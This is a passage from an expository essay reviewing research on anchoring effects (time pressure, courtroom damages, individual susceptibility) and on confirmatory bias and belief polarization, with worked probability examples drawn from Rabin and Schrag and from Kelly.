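| More extreme anchors | – | Stronger anchoring |
| A second mental task (cognitive load) | – | Stronger anchoring |

The metastudy also found that people who thought they knew more about the subject were less anchored. Neither the precision of the anchor nor a page break between the anchor and the estimate made much difference.

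The meta-analysis and the metastudy have conflicting results on incentives. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier preprint that combined the two, already reported this difference. The metastudy is the better evidence here because it compared people with and without incentives under otherwise similar conditions. Paying people to be accurate probably does little to protect them from an anchor.

More extreme anchors can raise g without making people more suggestible. Suppose that people always move a quarter of the way towards an anchor. Moving the anchors twice as far apart will then double the gap between the two groups' average estimates, which raises g, but the anchoring index will stay at 0.25.

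### Adjusting too little

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described this as a repeated check. A person asks whether the anchor is a plausible answer and, if it isn't, moves away from it and asks again, stopping at the first value that seems plausible. Since a range of values usually seems plausible, people stop at the edge of that range nearest the anchor. Someone who thinks the Eiffel Tower is between 250 and 400 metres tall would stop at 400 coming down from an anchor of 800, and at 250 coming up from 100.

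*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) turns this account into a formula. In the formula, a person moves away from the anchor in equal steps, with equal pauses between them, up to a maximum number of steps. If each step is 100 metres, each pause is a second and the maximum is four steps, someone who starts at 800 metres will reach 600 after two seconds and 400 after four, and stay there. If they have to answer after two seconds, their estimate will be closer to the anchor, so the account predicts stronger anchoring when people have less time.

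Some earlier evidence supported the idea that people adjust away from an anchor in steps. In one experiment, participants wrote down each adjustment as they made it, and moved steadily away from the anchor in shrinking steps. But the task was a price negotiation, where people normally make a series of offers. Five earlier publications reported mixed results on the effect of time, and none was preregistered. Röseler and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with a total of 898 people.

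**River lengths.** In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. Each question came with a hint that the river was longer than half its true length or shorter than twice its true length. The list had 30 rivers, but the analysis used only the first six, because even slow participants were expected to reach those. Half the participants had no time limit, and the other half had about two minutes for the whole list, less than the fastest person had needed in a trial run.

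Estimates were on average 1,567 km longer after high anchors than after low ones, which is a very large effect. The gap was 1,629 km with the time limit and 1,507 km without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, it isn't clear that the time limit worked. Röseler and colleagues asked three questions to check whether people felt rushed, but the answers weren't consistent enough to combine. In that case, they had planned to rely on the statement "I hurried up", and the two groups agreed with it almost equally (average ratings of 3.88 and 3.82). But the group with the limit scored much higher on another of the three, "I felt time pressure".

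The completion times may explain this. People without a limit answered nearly all 30 questions in a median of 266 seconds, or about 9 seconds per river. Most people with the limit answered only 12 to 17 questions in about 124 seconds, or 7 to 10 seconds per river. They may have felt time pressure without spending much less time on each estimate. Röseler and colleagues accept that this study has limited value by itself, since people could also have adjusted their estimates faster instead of stopping earlier.

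In the second study, 290 people had 4, 10, 16 or 22 seconds per question to estimate the distance between two European cities. They answered by clicking on a line that ran from 0 to 1,300 km. A mark on the line showed the anchor, which was 40% above or below the true distance. Having less time made no difference to the estimates.

But the usual effect had also reversed. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered the estimates by about 56 km. The hints may have caused this, because someone who knows only that a distance is more than 250 km, on a line that ends at 1,300, may click somewhere in the middle of the remaining range. If the hint is "less than 575 km", that middle is much lower. Whatever the cause, a study without ordinary anchoring can't show whether time pressure makes ordinary anchoring stronger. All participants also had to click during the last two seconds, so everyone was equally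 rushed at the end.

**Counting letters.** In the third study, 60 people in a laboratory saw a grid of the letters b and d for two seconds. They then chose between two possible numbers of b's, the true one and a wrong one. On some trials they first saw a hint, such as that there were more than 15, and the wrong number was the one closer to the hint. They had either one second to answer or as long as they liked. The hints did not significantly increase wrong answers, with or without time pressure. The results leaned slightly in the predicted direction, and the study had fewer participants than the 100 Röseler and colleagues had planned for.

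**Classic questions.** The fourth study analysed the answers of 368 people to three questions that researchers had used since 1995: the height of the tallest redwood, the number of UN members and the top speed of a house cat. Participants saw an anchor for five seconds, presented as another participant's answer. Half of them then had at most seven seconds to reply. The limit cut the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds. The high-anchor group's estimates were about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the low-anchor group's, but anchoring was no stronger under time pressure.

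Röseler and colleagues combined the four studies and found a correlation of 0.02 between time pressure and the strength of anchoring, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Two of the four studies produced no ordinary anchoring for time pressure to strengthen, so this estimate is less precise than it seems. Most of the evidence against the prediction that time pressure strengthens anchoring therefore comes from the classic questions. For those questions, the researchers had to exclude 52 people who missed the seven-second limit and who may have needed longest to adjust.

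The result is still a serious problem for a model in which people move steadily away from an anchor over several seconds. Röseler and colleagues reject that model but keep the idea of adjustment. They suggest that people may move away from the anchor and then partly back, so extra time doesn't necessarily take them further from it.

Other evidence on whether adjustment takes effort is mixed. If it does, distracting people should make them stop adjusting sooner, and the metastudy did find stronger anchoring under cognitive load. But Röseler (2024) reports three replications of Epley and Gilovich's work, with 657 people, in which load made no difference. Neither did warning people about anchoring or how much they liked effortful thought. The metastudy was three times as large, so its result on load deserves more weight. Its overall pattern also fitted adjustment better than most rival explanations.

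### Selective memory, distorted scales and hints

Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack's selective accessibility model attributes anchoring to memory. To decide whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than 800 metres, people consider whether it could be 800 metres tall and recall facts that fit, such as how it towers over Paris. These facts are still fresh in their minds when they estimate its height. The model predicts that anchoring lasts for some time, and it can explain why Mussweiler found an effect after a week. It also predicts that anchoring depends on the comparison question, because that question prompts the search for facts.

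Several results count against the model. In experiments by Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon, people who compared a GPS device's price with an anchor later shifted their estimates of a camera's price about as much as people who had compared the camera's price with the anchor. Facts about GPS devices should not have helped much with the camera. Röseler and colleagues think two later sets of experiments falsified the model. In one set, by the psychologist Štěpán Bahník, anchors did not bring to mind examples that matched their value. The metastudy's results also fit the model poorly.

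Frederick and Mochon proposed instead that an anchor changes how large other numbers seem. After someone has thought about 800 metres, 300 metres seems small, so they choose a higher number to express the same idea of a tall tower. The anchor changes the number they give without changing their belief about the tower. This scale distortion theory explains the camera result and why estimating a raccoon's weight affects a later estimate of a giraffe's. But under this theory, the distortion should be brief, and considering another number on the same scale should replace it.

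*Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) tested this prediction with 512 people in Prague. Participants compared the sizes of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower and Angel Falls, with numbers between 1 and 1,000 metres from an on-screen slot machine. After all 13 comparisons, they estimated the sizes in the same order, so 12 other questions about metres came between each anchor and its estimate.

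The original anchors still had a clear effect. An anchor of 1,000 led to estimates about 234 metres higher than an anchor of 1, an anchoring index of roughly 0.23. The scale theory predicts a stronger pull from the estimate people had just given for the previous object, since that was their latest use of the scale. That estimate had a much smaller effect, which did not clearly hold across different objects. Defenders of the theory could reply that people recalled the anchors when making their estimates, or that they used a separate scale for each object. The second reply would leave the theory with little to explain, since Bahník's objects included several tall structures that people measured in the same units.

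Bahník's results also count against numeric priming, the idea that a number simply stays in people's minds and they give it as their answer, since twelve other numbers had come in between. Studies that seemed to support numeric priming have tended not to replicate. Schley and Weingarten's finding that numbers seen in passing have little or no effect is further evidence against it.

The fourth explanation is that people treat the anchor as a hint. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a tower is taller than 800 metres probably has a reason for choosing 800. This explanation predicts more anchoring on informative numbers, which the metastudy found. It also predicts no anchoring when people know the number is random. Bahník's participants watched the slot machine produce each number and still moved towards it, so hints can't be the whole explanation. They probably account for part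 of the effect, which would also explain why random anchors tend to have less influence than others.

None of these explanations covers every result. Adjustment and hints could work together. A person might start from a number because someone mentioned it and then adjust less if the number seems to come from a good source.

### Whether some people are easier to anchor

If people differ in how easily an anchor sways them, researchers should be able to give each person a score. A common method is to calculate what fraction of the distance from the anchor to the right answer someone moves. For example, the Rio Grande is 1,885 miles long, so someone who starts with an anchor of 5,000 miles and answers 3,000 has moved 2,000 of the 3,115 miles, a score of 0.64. A score of 0 means they repeated the anchor, and 1 means they gave the right answer.

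Such scores are only useful if a person who is easily anchored on a question about rivers also tends to be easily anchored on other questions. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) calculated scores in four ways, using data from 41 studies with 9,825 participants. The average correlation between people's scores on two questions was only about 0.13, while researchers usually want at least 0.3. Where the correlations were high, the scores seemed to measure mostly whether a person tended to give large numbers, rather than how easily they were anchored.

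Asking more questions can make up for weak correlations, because the errors average out. With a correlation of 0.13 between questions, the standard formula gives about 16 questions for a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum. Weber and Röseler (2025) came close to testing this in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*. They asked 78 people questions about a wide range of subjects, and 17 of the questions were usable. Anchors had a significant effect on the answers to 14 of them. But three of the four scoring methods had negative reliabilities, which the researchers set to zero, and the fourth had a reliability of only 0.15.

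Researchers have reported links between anchoring and intelligence, narcissism and other traits, but individual anchoring scores are too unreliable to support them. People may still differ in how easily they are anchored, though how much they know about each subject could matter more than any general tendency. Someone who follows football may ignore a silly anchor for the size of a pitch but accept one for the price of a car.

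### Anchoring in court

Courts often have to choose a number, such as a prison term or an amount of damages, and the law rarely fixes it exactly. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues combined 29 experimental studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them lawyers, judges or law students. Participants read about a case or watched a mock trial, then decided on a sum or a sentence. Some studies compared a group that saw an anchor with one that did not, and others compared a high anchor with a low one. The table shows the effects as Cohen's d, which is nearly the same measure as Hedges' g.

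| | Anchor or no anchor | High or low anchor |
|--|--|--|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Laypeople | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Irrelevant anchors only | 0.52 | 0.72 |

The corrected figures are about a third lower. Bystranowski and colleagues warn that such corrections are uncertain when studies differ this much. Even the corrected effects are large enough to matter to a defendant awaiting sentencing.

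Legal professionals were slightly less anchored than laypeople in both kinds of study, but the differences were not statistically significant. Irrelevant anchors, such as an award in an unrelated case or a figure that the law required people to ignore, still had a clear effect. In experiments by the psychologist Birte Englich and colleagues, a prosecutor's demand influenced the sentences participants gave even when they knew the number was random.

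The plaintiff's demand had one of the strongest effects. A defendant can reply with a lower figure, but the evidence is mixed on whether this helps. The effect was smaller with a counter-figure (0.40) than without one (0.63) in comparisons with a group that saw no anchor, but larger with a counter-figure in comparisons between high and low anchors. A legal cap on damages can also be an anchor. A jury that would have awarded $100,000 may award more if it knows that the law limits awards to $500,000.

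The evidence is mixed on whether lawyers should demand as much as possible. Medium anchors had the largest average effects in these studies, although not by a significant margin. Some researchers have found that an absurd demand damages the plaintiff's credibility and lowers the award, while others have found that awards keep rising even with extreme demands. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, a summary of the meta-analysis for practitioners, recommends a high but not absurd demand.

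### When it is reasonable to move towards the number

Some of this movement may be reasonable. A plaintiff's lawyer has read the medical records, and lawyers probably demand more when injuries are worse, so a high demand is some evidence of serious harm. A juror who takes it into account isn't making the same mistake as someone who relies on a random number from a wheel.

How far to move depends on how accurate the number is compared with the person's own estimate. If both are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best combination gives the outside number this weight:

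weight = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (the number's error)²)

Suppose Tom thinks a river is 1,000 km long and is typically wrong by 400 km. A friend who is typically wrong by 800 km says 2,000 km. The weight on the friend's estimate is 400² / (400² + 800²), or 0.2, so Tom should move a fifth of the way toward it, to 1,200 km. If the friend had read the number off a lottery ticket, the weight would be zero and Tom should keep his estimate of 1,000 km.

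The same formula can be used to estimate how much weight people gave the wheel of fortune. Medians of 25% and 45% would be expected if people would otherwise have answered about 34% and gave the wheel's number a weight of 0.36. That weight would be right for an adviser whose typical error was a third larger than their own. The weight of 0.23 for Bahník's slot machine would be right for an adviser whose typical error was 1.8 times as large as their own.

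Courtroom experiments are harder to judge. The researchers vary the demand while holding the injury constant, so they know that the demand carries no information about the injury. Each juror sees only one demand and doesn't know that it is uninformative. The awards could therefore differ between groups even if every juror responded sensibly to the figure.

Two findings suggest that sensible reasoning doesn't fully explain the effect. Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein found in 1996 that higher demands raised awards without making people think that the plaintiff had suffered more. If the jurors had read the demand as evidence of harm, their view of the harm should have changed too. In the comparisons with no anchor, irrelevant numbers had nearly as much effect as relevant ones (d = 0.52 against 0.59), although sensible jurors should have been influenced much less by the irrelevant ones.

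A plaintiff's demand also differs from a friend's guess because the plaintiff gains from a higher award. If lawyers know that courts move towards their demands, they will ask for more than they expect to get. A juror should correct for this before giving the demand any weight, but can only guess by how much.

### How to resist an anchor

Simply warning people about anchoring seems to do little to reduce it. Weber and Röseler explained anchoring to their participants and asked them not to let the anchors influence them, but most of the anchors still did. Their study had no unwarned group, so the warning may have helped somewhat. The replications that Röseler reports included an unwarned group and found no benefit from the warning.

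Even so, both the meta-analysis and the metastudy found that debiasing measures reduced anchoring on average. These measures vary widely, so some probably work better than a warning. Legal experiments offer some support for holding people accountable for the accuracy of their figure, and some researchers have tried presenting damages as a daily amount instead of a lump sum. Bystranowski and colleagues found too few studies of these methods to compare them, and consider it too early to base court policy on them.

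Another approach is to make an estimate before seeing the other number. The outside number then has less influence, but the person's own estimate becomes an anchor too. In studies of advice-taking, which use this order, participants usually stay too close to their own first figure. Estimating first helps if the outside number is random but hurts if it comes from someone who knows more.

Courts could also tell judges and juries the average award in similar cases, as Bystranowski and colleagues suggest. Jurors would probably move towards that average as they do towards any other anchor, but it would at least reflect what comparable plaintiffs received.

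## How an early hypothesis changes the reading of later evidence

An anchor can shift an estimate even if it has nothing to do with the question. An early hypothesis can do more, because people use it to interpret later evidence. For example, an unclear answer may seem original to a teacher who already thinks the pupil is clever, but confused to one who thinks the pupil is slow.

Psychologists call it confirmatory bias when someone misreads evidence against their current hypothesis as evidence for it. In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) distinguish this from losing interest in new information. Someone who stops paying attention after making up their mind stays as confident as before, while someone with confirmatory bias becomes more confident. Losing interest can be sensible when new information probably won't change the answer, since processing it takes effort.

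### Blurred pictures

In 1964 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed roughly 90 viewers slides that gradually came into focus. Some viewers started with a very blurred picture and others with a slightly blurred one, but the focusing stopped at the same point for everyone, while the picture was still too blurred to recognise easily. Fewer than a quarter of those who started with severe blur recognised the picture, compared with over half of those who started with slight blur. Bruner and Potter proposed that viewers guess from the poor image and then find it hard to give up the guess.

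*Object identification in preschool children and adults* (Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff, 2005) reports a similar effect in 48 children aged three to five and 16 adults. The researchers blurred line drawings of everyday things, shrank them, cropped them or covered them with visual noise. A computer then made each drawing clearer in up to 30 steps, starting from the worst version for half the drawings and from midway for the other half. In every age group and with all four methods, people needed a clearer picture to recognise an object when they had started with the worst version. The effect weakened with age for blurred and cropped drawings.

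Part of this difference may come from timing. To keep the total viewing time equal, the researchers showed each step for 0.6 seconds when a drawing started at its least clear and for 1.2 seconds when it started midway. If someone took a second to press the key after recognising the object, the drawing would clear by about 1.7 more steps at the faster rate and 0.8 at the slower one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest repeating the study with equal time per step.

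The measured effect of an early view also depends on how researchers count successes. When viewers can answer at every step, those who start early will already have named the easy objects, so most of the objects left for later steps are hard. In one experiment with drawings partly hidden by strips of paper, people who had already seen six poorer versions named only 11% of the drawings they had not yet recognised, while people with no earlier view named 54%. But when the drawings named at earlier steps were included, the people with earlier views did at least as well. Bruner and Potter asked for an answer only at the end, so their result doesn't have this problem.

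The way the pictures were degraded probably explains more of the disagreement. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports seven experiments with blurred, blocky and fragmented pictures. Starting with a more blurred version made recognition harder, even when viewers spent up to 105 seconds on other pictures in between. Blocky pictures produced a weaker effect. When viewers saw only scattered squares of a picture, with more squares added each time, the effect was not statistically significant.

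Rohrlich and colleagues think that blur misleads people because it leaves an overall shape that they can group wrongly. For example, many viewers took two suitcases for a camera, with the smaller case as the lens. Guessing wrong did not seem to make the picture harder to recognize, since the chance of a correct answer was 44% after a wrong guess and 43% after no guess. This comparison is rough because people probably declined to guess on harder pictures. Viewers may therefore get stuck on a way of seeing the picture rather than on a belief about what it shows.

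In *Children struggle beyond preschool-age in a continuous version of the ambiguous figures*, children saw one object change into another over a series of pictures and named the new object about two pictures later than adults did. Stöttinger, Priewasser and Rafetseder (2026), in *Children require more evidence to revise beliefs under gradual perceptual change*, tested whether children were slower simply because they found the individual pictures hard to recognise. In the first of three experiments, 58 children aged three to six saw some series in order, such as a frog turning into a dog over 15 pictures, and others shuffled. When the pictures were in order, the children needed to see more of the new object before they named it, even though the researchers had told them to expect a change.

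Earlier pictures affect how children read later ones, but this does not show that the children reasoned badly. If the last picture showed a frog and the next is nearly identical, they can reasonably expect another frog. A test for confirmatory bias needs evidence that should push people one way or leave them where they are. People show the bias if the evidence instead pushes them further towards what they already thought.

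### The same evidence, read in opposite ways

In 1983 the psychologists John Darley and Paget Gross asked 70 students to judge the school ability of a nine-year-old girl. All of them watched a video of her playing. For half the students, the setting was a well-off suburb and a fact sheet described her parents as graduates in white-collar jobs. For the other half, it was a poor city neighbourhood and her parents had blue-collar jobs and had not gone beyond high school. Some students in each half then also watched her answer questions, with mixed success. These were their average estimates of her reading level, in school grades:

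| Background shown | Without the question video | With the question video |
|--|--|--|
| Well-off | 4.29 | 4.67 |
| Poor | 3.90 | 3.71 |
| Gap | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The students who watched her answer questions all saw the same performance, yet the gap more than doubled. Rabin and Schrag left out the results for the other subjects because, they say, reading gave the weakest support for confirmatory bias.

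A better-known experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) tested how people respond to mixed evidence about the death penalty. From 151 students who had filled in a questionnaire, they chose 24 supporters, who believed it deters murder, and 24 opponents, who doubted this. Each student read about studies on both sides, with criticisms of each, and rated how their views had changed. Supporters reported becoming more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents less. Psychologists call this belief polarization. They use the term biased assimilation for the underlying tendency to accept welcome findings readily and look for faults in unwelcome ones.

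Darley and Gross's experiment is the cleaner test because they created the difference in opinion themselves, by showing different backgrounds to two groups of students who were otherwise alike. In Lord, Ross and Lepper's study, the supporters and opponents of the death penalty already differed, probably in more ways than their view of deterrence. For example, they may have trusted different kinds of research, and would then have read the studies differently whatever they believed about deterrence. The study also relied on students' own reports of how far their views had moved, and people may say they are more convinced without having changed their minds.

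Judging an unwelcome study to be worse can be reasonable. Suppose that 80% of studies are sound, that a sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and that a flawed one gets it 50% of the time. A study then finds no deterrence. Someone who was 90% confident of deterrence should now think there is a 41% chance that the study is flawed, while someone who was only 10% confident should think there is a 13% chance. But the likelihood ratio for deterrence is 0.18 to 0.82 for both of them, so both should become less confident of it, the believer dropping from 90% to 66% and the sceptic from 10% to about 2%.

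It is a mistake to dismiss a study because it conflicts with a hypothesis and then count the hypothesis as having survived a test. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher who marks two equally unclear exam answers differently because one student has done better in the past. That may be a reasonable way to mark, but the reasoning becomes circular if the teacher then treats the difference in marks as new evidence that one student is better.

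Even polarization can be reasonable if people disagree about something that affects what the evidence means. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) gives the example of two doctors considering whether a patient has Disease 1 or Disease 2. A test shows high cholesterol, which is most likely if the patient has Disease 1 and low blood sugar, or Disease 2 and high blood sugar. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.8 in those cases and 0.2 otherwise. A doctor who is 60% confident of Disease 1 and 90% confident of low blood sugar should then become 81% confident of Disease 1, while a colleague who is 60% confident of Disease 2 and 90% confident of high blood sugar should become 81% confident of Disease 2.

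If the doctors disagreed only about the disease, the test would have the same likelihood ratio for both, and they would have to revise their beliefs in the same direction. Jern and colleagues show that this also holds when the doctors disagree about other things, as long as those things affect the test result only through the disease.

They suggest that the death-penalty students could have reasoned like the doctors. Suppose a supporter thinks that most researchers oppose the death penalty and tend to find what they expect. A study that found no deterrent effect would then be unsurprising whether or not the death penalty works, but a study that found one would be impressive. An opponent who thinks that most researchers support the death penalty would draw the opposite conclusion from the same studies. But Lord, Ross and Lepper had chosen supporters who thought that most of the research agreed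 with them. The explanation could still hold if the students believed that researchers' opinions differed from what the research found, but needing this assumption makes it less natural.

Similar reasoning could apply to the girl's video. A student might attribute a missed easy question to boredom if the child was well-off and to ignorance if she was poor. Whether that was reasonable would depend on the student's grounds for the assumption, and a fact sheet about the parents' jobs provides few.

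### Later experiments on unwelcome evidence

If opposed groups usually moved apart when they saw the same evidence, giving people facts about a political issue would often do harm. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) tested this with three large experiments, defining backlash as a change of view in the opposite direction from the information. Participants first stated their views, and the researchers later assigned them at random to see different information. Comparing these groups showed the effect of the information without asking participants how far they had moved.

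One of the experiments, on gun control, involved 2,122 people from a nationally representative American sample. It took place in June 2016, shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, when backlash seemed especially likely. Participants saw graphs suggesting that gun control reduced deaths and assaults, graphs suggesting the opposite, or no graphs. Neither supporters nor opponents of stricter laws showed evidence of backlash.

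Another experiment asked 1,169 people about raising the minimum wage. The published article printed the wrong table for one of the questions, and its *Errata* supplies the right one. These are the effects on support for a rise, in scale points, after adjusting for participants' earlier views and backgrounds:

| Earlier view of a rise | Information in favour | Information against |
|--|--|--|
| Opposed | +0.77 | −0.13 |
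| Moderate | +0.55 | −0.66 |
| In favour | +0.35 | −0.48 |

All six effects are in the direction of the information, and only the −0.13 is too small to distinguish from zero. Opponents of a rise moved most in response to arguments for it, but they also had more room to move up the scale, so this doesn't mean they found those arguments more convincing than supporters did.

The remaining experiment, with 686 participants, returned to the death penalty. The estimates imply that reading two studies in favour of it, rather than two against, would raise support by 0.68 points among supporters and 0.23 among opponents. For supporters, nearly all of this difference came from the studies against the death penalty, which lowered their support. The separate estimates for opponents were not statistically significant, so opponents may not have changed their views at all.

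Wood's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* reports a similar result for factual corrections. Earlier research had found that some conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading that it had none. Across five new experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, no correction had this effect.

Guess and Coppock point out that an average can hide a few people whose views shifted away from the evidence. Their results also don't rule out biased assimilation, since people can unfairly discount an unwelcome study and still shift slightly towards its conclusion. But the results do suggest that the 1979 result is a poor guide to how people usually respond to political evidence. Darley and Gross's result may be compatible with the later ones because a child's mixed performance is open to interpretation, while a graph of gun deaths plainly supports one side.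 But people who correctly see which side the evidence favours can still give it too little weight.

### When early or late items weigh more

Confirmatory bias should make early evidence count for more, which psychologists call a primacy effect. But many experiments find the opposite, a recency effect, in which the latest item has the most influence. Both violate the principle that the order of evidence shouldn't matter. In 1992 Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed an account of when each effect occurs.

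In their account, people hold a current opinion and adjust it for each new item. Evidence against a claim takes away a share of the person's remaining confidence, while evidence for it closes a share of the gap to certainty. The same item therefore has a larger effect when it goes against a strong opinion. Suppose that the share is 60% and that someone starts at 50%:

- After evidence for and then evidence against, they go to 80% and then down to 32%.
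- After evidence against and then evidence for, they go to 20% and then up to 68%.

The later item has more influence in both cases. Under Bayes' rule, equally strong items on opposite sides cancel, so the person would end at 50% in either order.

Hogarth and Einhorn argued that late items have more influence mainly when people give a new opinion after every item. When people give one opinion at the end, they tend to form an impression from the first items and adjust it once for the rest, so early items have more influence. Complicated items shift influence towards the late ones, because people have to deal with them one at a time even when nobody asks for an opinion until the end. A long series shifts influence towards the early items, because people get tired or set in their views and adjust less and less.

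| | An opinion after every item | One opinion at the end |
|--|--|--|
| A few simple items | Late items weigh more | Early items weigh more |
| A few complicated items | Late items weigh more | Late items weigh more |
| A long series | Shift towards early items | Shift towards early items |

A juror who hears two days of testimony before reaching a verdict and a manager who scores each of four job candidates right after the interview should therefore make different mistakes. A primacy effect also isn't enough to establish confirmatory bias, because in Hogarth and Einhorn's account people may understand which side each item supports and still give the later ones too little weight.

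### A model of misread evidence

Rabin and Schrag worked out what would happen if people misread evidence. In their model, a teacher starts with no opinion about which of two pupils is smarter, Marta (hypothesis A) or Bart (hypothesis B). She receives a series of equally strong signals, each of which points to the truth with probability θ, where θ is more than one half. When she leans towards one hypothesis, she has a probability q of misreading a signal for the other as support for the one she favours. She reads all other signals correctly, doesn't know about her bias and otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

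Suppose θ is 0.7, q is 0.3, and the teacher believes she has seen three signals for Marta followed by two for Bart. She gives each signal for Marta a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, and each signal for Bart a ratio of 0.43. Two signals from each side cancel, which leaves one for Marta and a credence of 70%.

Now consider an observer who knows about the bias and the order of the signals the teacher reported, but has no other information about the pupils. The first signal is trustworthy, because the teacher had no opinion when she read it. By the second, she leaned towards Marta, so a report in Marta's favour could be a misreading. If Marta is smarter, the chance of such a report is

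0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79

and if Bart is smarter, it is

0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.51

The ratio is only 1.55. The two signals for Bart keep their full strength, because the teacher never invents evidence against her own view.

| Signal the teacher reports | Teacher's ratio | Observer's ratio |
|--|--|--|
| Marta | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Marta | 2.33 | 1.55 |
| Marta | 2.33 | 1.55 |
| Bart | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Bart | 0.43 | 0.43 |
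| All five multiplied | 2.33 | 1.03 |
| Credence that Marta is smarter | 70% | 51% |

The teacher is overconfident by 19 points. If she had reported the two signals for Bart first and then the three for Marta, she would again be 70% confident in Marta, but the observer would be 78% confident. She would have changed her mind despite a bias towards Bart, so the evidence for Marta would probably be stronger than she realised. People who have only recently changed their minds may therefore be underconfident in their new view. On average, though, people are overconfident, because they have usually spent most of their time leaning towards the view they now hold.

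The effect of order is even clearer if the real signals stay the same. Suppose three really favour Marta and two really favour Bart. If Marta's come first, the teacher will certainly end up favouring Marta, because Bart's two signals can't outnumber Marta's three. If Bart's come first, the teacher has to read the next two signals correctly, even though they contradict her view, to reach a tie before the last one. The chance of this is 0.7 × 0.7, so she ends up favouring Marta only 49% of the time.

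More evidence doesn't always help. Suppose that Bart is smarter but the teacher leans towards Marta. She will read the next signal as favouring Marta if it really does, which has probability 1 − θ, or if it favours Bart and she misreads it, which has probability qθ. Her mistaken belief strengthens on average if these add up to more than one half:

1 − θ + qθ > 1/2, which means q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

For θ = 0.7, the threshold is 0.286. The teacher in the example, whose q is 0.3, is just above it and has a 51% chance of reading the next signal as favouring Marta. Below the threshold, someone who receives enough evidence will always abandon a false belief and settle on the truth, but above it they may never do so.

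Rabin and Schrag's formula gives the chance that a person who starts with no opinion ends up permanently wrong. In each round, the first signal moves the person toward one view, and they then either return to having no opinion or never do. Returning starts another round, so the chance depends on how often a round ends in permanent error compared with permanent success. The person ends up wrong about 2% of the time when q is 0.3 and 19% of the time when q is 0.5.

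When evidence is weak, a person who starts with a false belief can become certain of it with very little bias, because the threshold falls towards zero as θ approaches one half. For example, someone who starts out 60% confident in the wrong hypothesis, receives signals that are right 55.1% of the time and misreads a third of the contrary ones has nearly an 80% chance of never correcting that belief. Rabin and Schrag themselves doubt that people pay attention to feedback this weak.

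In extreme cases, the observer should believe the opposite of what the biased person believes. If θ is 0.75, q is 0.95 and the person reports four signals for A and three for B, they will be 75% confident of A. An observer who knows the totals but not the order should be only 39% confident of A, because the three reports for B are probably correct readings and most of the reports for A are probably misreadings. Someone this biased has just over a 0.5% chance of producing such mixed reports. Reversals are more common when the bias is milder and the evidence weaker. If θ is 0.6 and q is 0.5, there is about a 27% chance that the observer should favour the other hypothesis after 50 signals. Even so, someone who knows only which hypothesis a biased person favours should favour it too.

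The values of q are only illustrations, and the model keeps q fixed however confident the person is. It also doesn't let people reinterpret old evidence, as they do when they change their minds and realise that "the signs were there all along". Rabin and Schrag considered a version in which people overlook contrary signals instead of misreading them, and expected it to give the same kinds of result. The bias would have to be stronger, though, because overlooking a signal leaves a belief unchanged instead of moving it the wrong way. The threshold for q doubles, to 0.571 when θ is 0.7.

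This difference matters because the death-penalty students don't seem to have misread anything. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, whom Kelly quotes, they recognized when findings went against their views, studied those findings carefully and made largely appropriate criticisms.

### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

Kelly asks whether people who respond in this way are being unreasonable. Suppose someone finds a real flaw in an argument, but only because they disliked the conclusion and kept looking. They reject the argument because of the flaw, which is just as real as if an admirer of the argument had found it. A dogmatist, by contrast, rejects the argument only because they think its conclusion must be false.

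People also look harder for other explanations when a fact is unwelcome. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than a neighbouring state without it. Someone who believes in deterrence is likely to accept it as the explanation and stop there. A sceptic may keep looking and notice that the first state is richer or has an older population.

Kelly argues that this difference affects what each of them should believe, because how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis depends on which rival explanations a person knows. He compares this with how Darwin's theory weakened the case for a divine designer of living things simply by offering another good explanation of the facts, even before anyone had shown that it was better.

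In an invented example, the believer and the sceptic both give the lower murder rate a probability of 0.8 if the death penalty deters murder. If it doesn't, the believer, who can think of no other good reason for the difference, gives it a probability of 0.2, while the sceptic, who has thought of the states' wealth, gives it 0.5. The likelihood ratio is then 4 for the believer and 1.6 for the sceptic.

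Looking for other explanations of evidence against what one already believes seems to conflict with the principle that the order of evidence shouldn't matter. Someone who first meets evidence for deterrence comes to believe in it and looks for other explanations of the evidence against it. If they had met the same evidence in the opposite order, they would have looked for other explanations of the evidence for it. Kelly replies that the two orders leave the person with different total evidence. Evidence in the narrow sense, meaning data such as crime figures, would be the same, but in the broad sense it includes everything a person is aware of that affects what they should believe, including possible explanations. The order affected which explanations they thought of. A person with the same data and the same explanations should reach the same conclusion, whatever order they came in.

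Kelly's defence covers only people who find something wrong with a study that contradicts their belief, or another way to explain its result. Lord, Ross and Lepper had suggested that people with good grounds for a belief may give more weight to studies that support it. Kelly rejects this, as he rejects outright dogmatism, because the resulting beliefs would depend on which studies the person saw first.

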